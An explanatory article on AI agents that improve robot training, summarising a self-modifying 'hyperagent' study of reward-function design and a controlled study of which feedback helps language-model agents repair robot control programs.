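RoboCoach revises a robot's training program, but the software that guides the revisions stays the same. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent rewrite that software too. In one test area, the agent wrote reward functions for simulated robots.

A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent and a meta agent. Here, the task agent reads a description of a robot task and writes a reward. The meta agent receives the program's files, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left, and edits the program, including its own code. At first, the task agent asks a language model only once.

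The search then repeats three steps:

1. Software picks a program from an archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few working descendants.
2. The program writes a modified version of itself.
3. Software tests the new version and adds it to the archive.

Suppose the rewards often fail because they use variables that don't exist. The meta agent could improve how the task agent writes rewards by making it check each variable before returning its code. If the meta agent also keeps repeating unsuccessful edits, it could improve how it makes later changes by giving itself a record of what it has tried. This example is hypothetical, but the hyperagents did develop memory that lasts between rounds and ways to track their own performance.

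Zhang and colleagues report that the gains in reward design carried over to held-out test tasks. Versions that could not improve the meta agent, or that kept no archive to explore from, made little or no progress.

They also took hyperagents that had practised on robot rewards and paper reviewing and had them produce agents for grading Olympiad-level maths solutions. The transferred hyperagents were still good at producing better agents, and nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, not the task agent. This suggests the hyperagents had learned something general about organising a search, because knowledge of robot rewards would be little use for grading maths.

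A hyperagent could change how it designed rewards, but its underlying language model did not change. In the main experiments, it also could not change the researchers' scoring or their rule for choosing which program to modify. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

### Which feedback helps

A loop can also fail because the agent doesn't understand the feedback it gets. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation with nine tasks and about 28,000 rollouts. The agents didn't edit reward functions but programs that control the robot directly. Each program combines skills such as locating an object, grasping it or planning a movement.

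In one experiment, Opus 5 revised its programs using different kinds of feedback. The table shows success rates on held-out scenes, averaged over five tasks and separately for three of them.

| Feedback | Average | Hanging a tool | Packing syringes | Meshing gears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial program) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Result of each episode | 25% | 7% | 90% | 10% |
| Result of each movement | 36% | 45% | 55% | 80% |
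| Result of each skill | 52% | 90% | 50% | 70% |

The tool-hanging task shows why feedback on each skill can help. The robot missed when it reached for the tool because the program had misjudged the position of the ring on the wrench. An agent that saw only the result of the episode kept changing the reaching code. Feedback on each skill exposed the error because it included the position that the program had estimated. Feedback on each movement left out steps such as locating an object, which involve no movement.

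More detailed feedback did not always help. Feedback on the whole episode worked best for the syringe task, where a syringe lying across the opening of its container already shows what went wrong.

The form of the feedback also affected the success rate. When the feedback gave positions relative to the room, the average success rate was 30%. Giving much the same information relative to the objects raised it to 40%, and marking useful parts, such as the ring on a wrench, raised it to 52%. The agents could have calculated the relative positions themselves, but they were often unreliable at it.

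Models also differed more in how well they repaired programs than in how well they wrote the first draft. With skills written by experts, Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 45% on the first draft, and GPT-6 Astra scored 43%. After two rounds of feedback, Opus 5 reached 74% and Astra 48%, while human-written programs scored 82%.

It is less certain that the same feedback would help an agent write rewards. A report on each stage of lifting a cube could show more than a success rate does, because it could show whether the robot failed to reach, grasp or raise the cube. But while an agent can look for the code that chose a bad grasp in a control program, a trained policy may grasp badly because of the reward, the observations or the learning settings. The agent usually has to train another policy to find out which.
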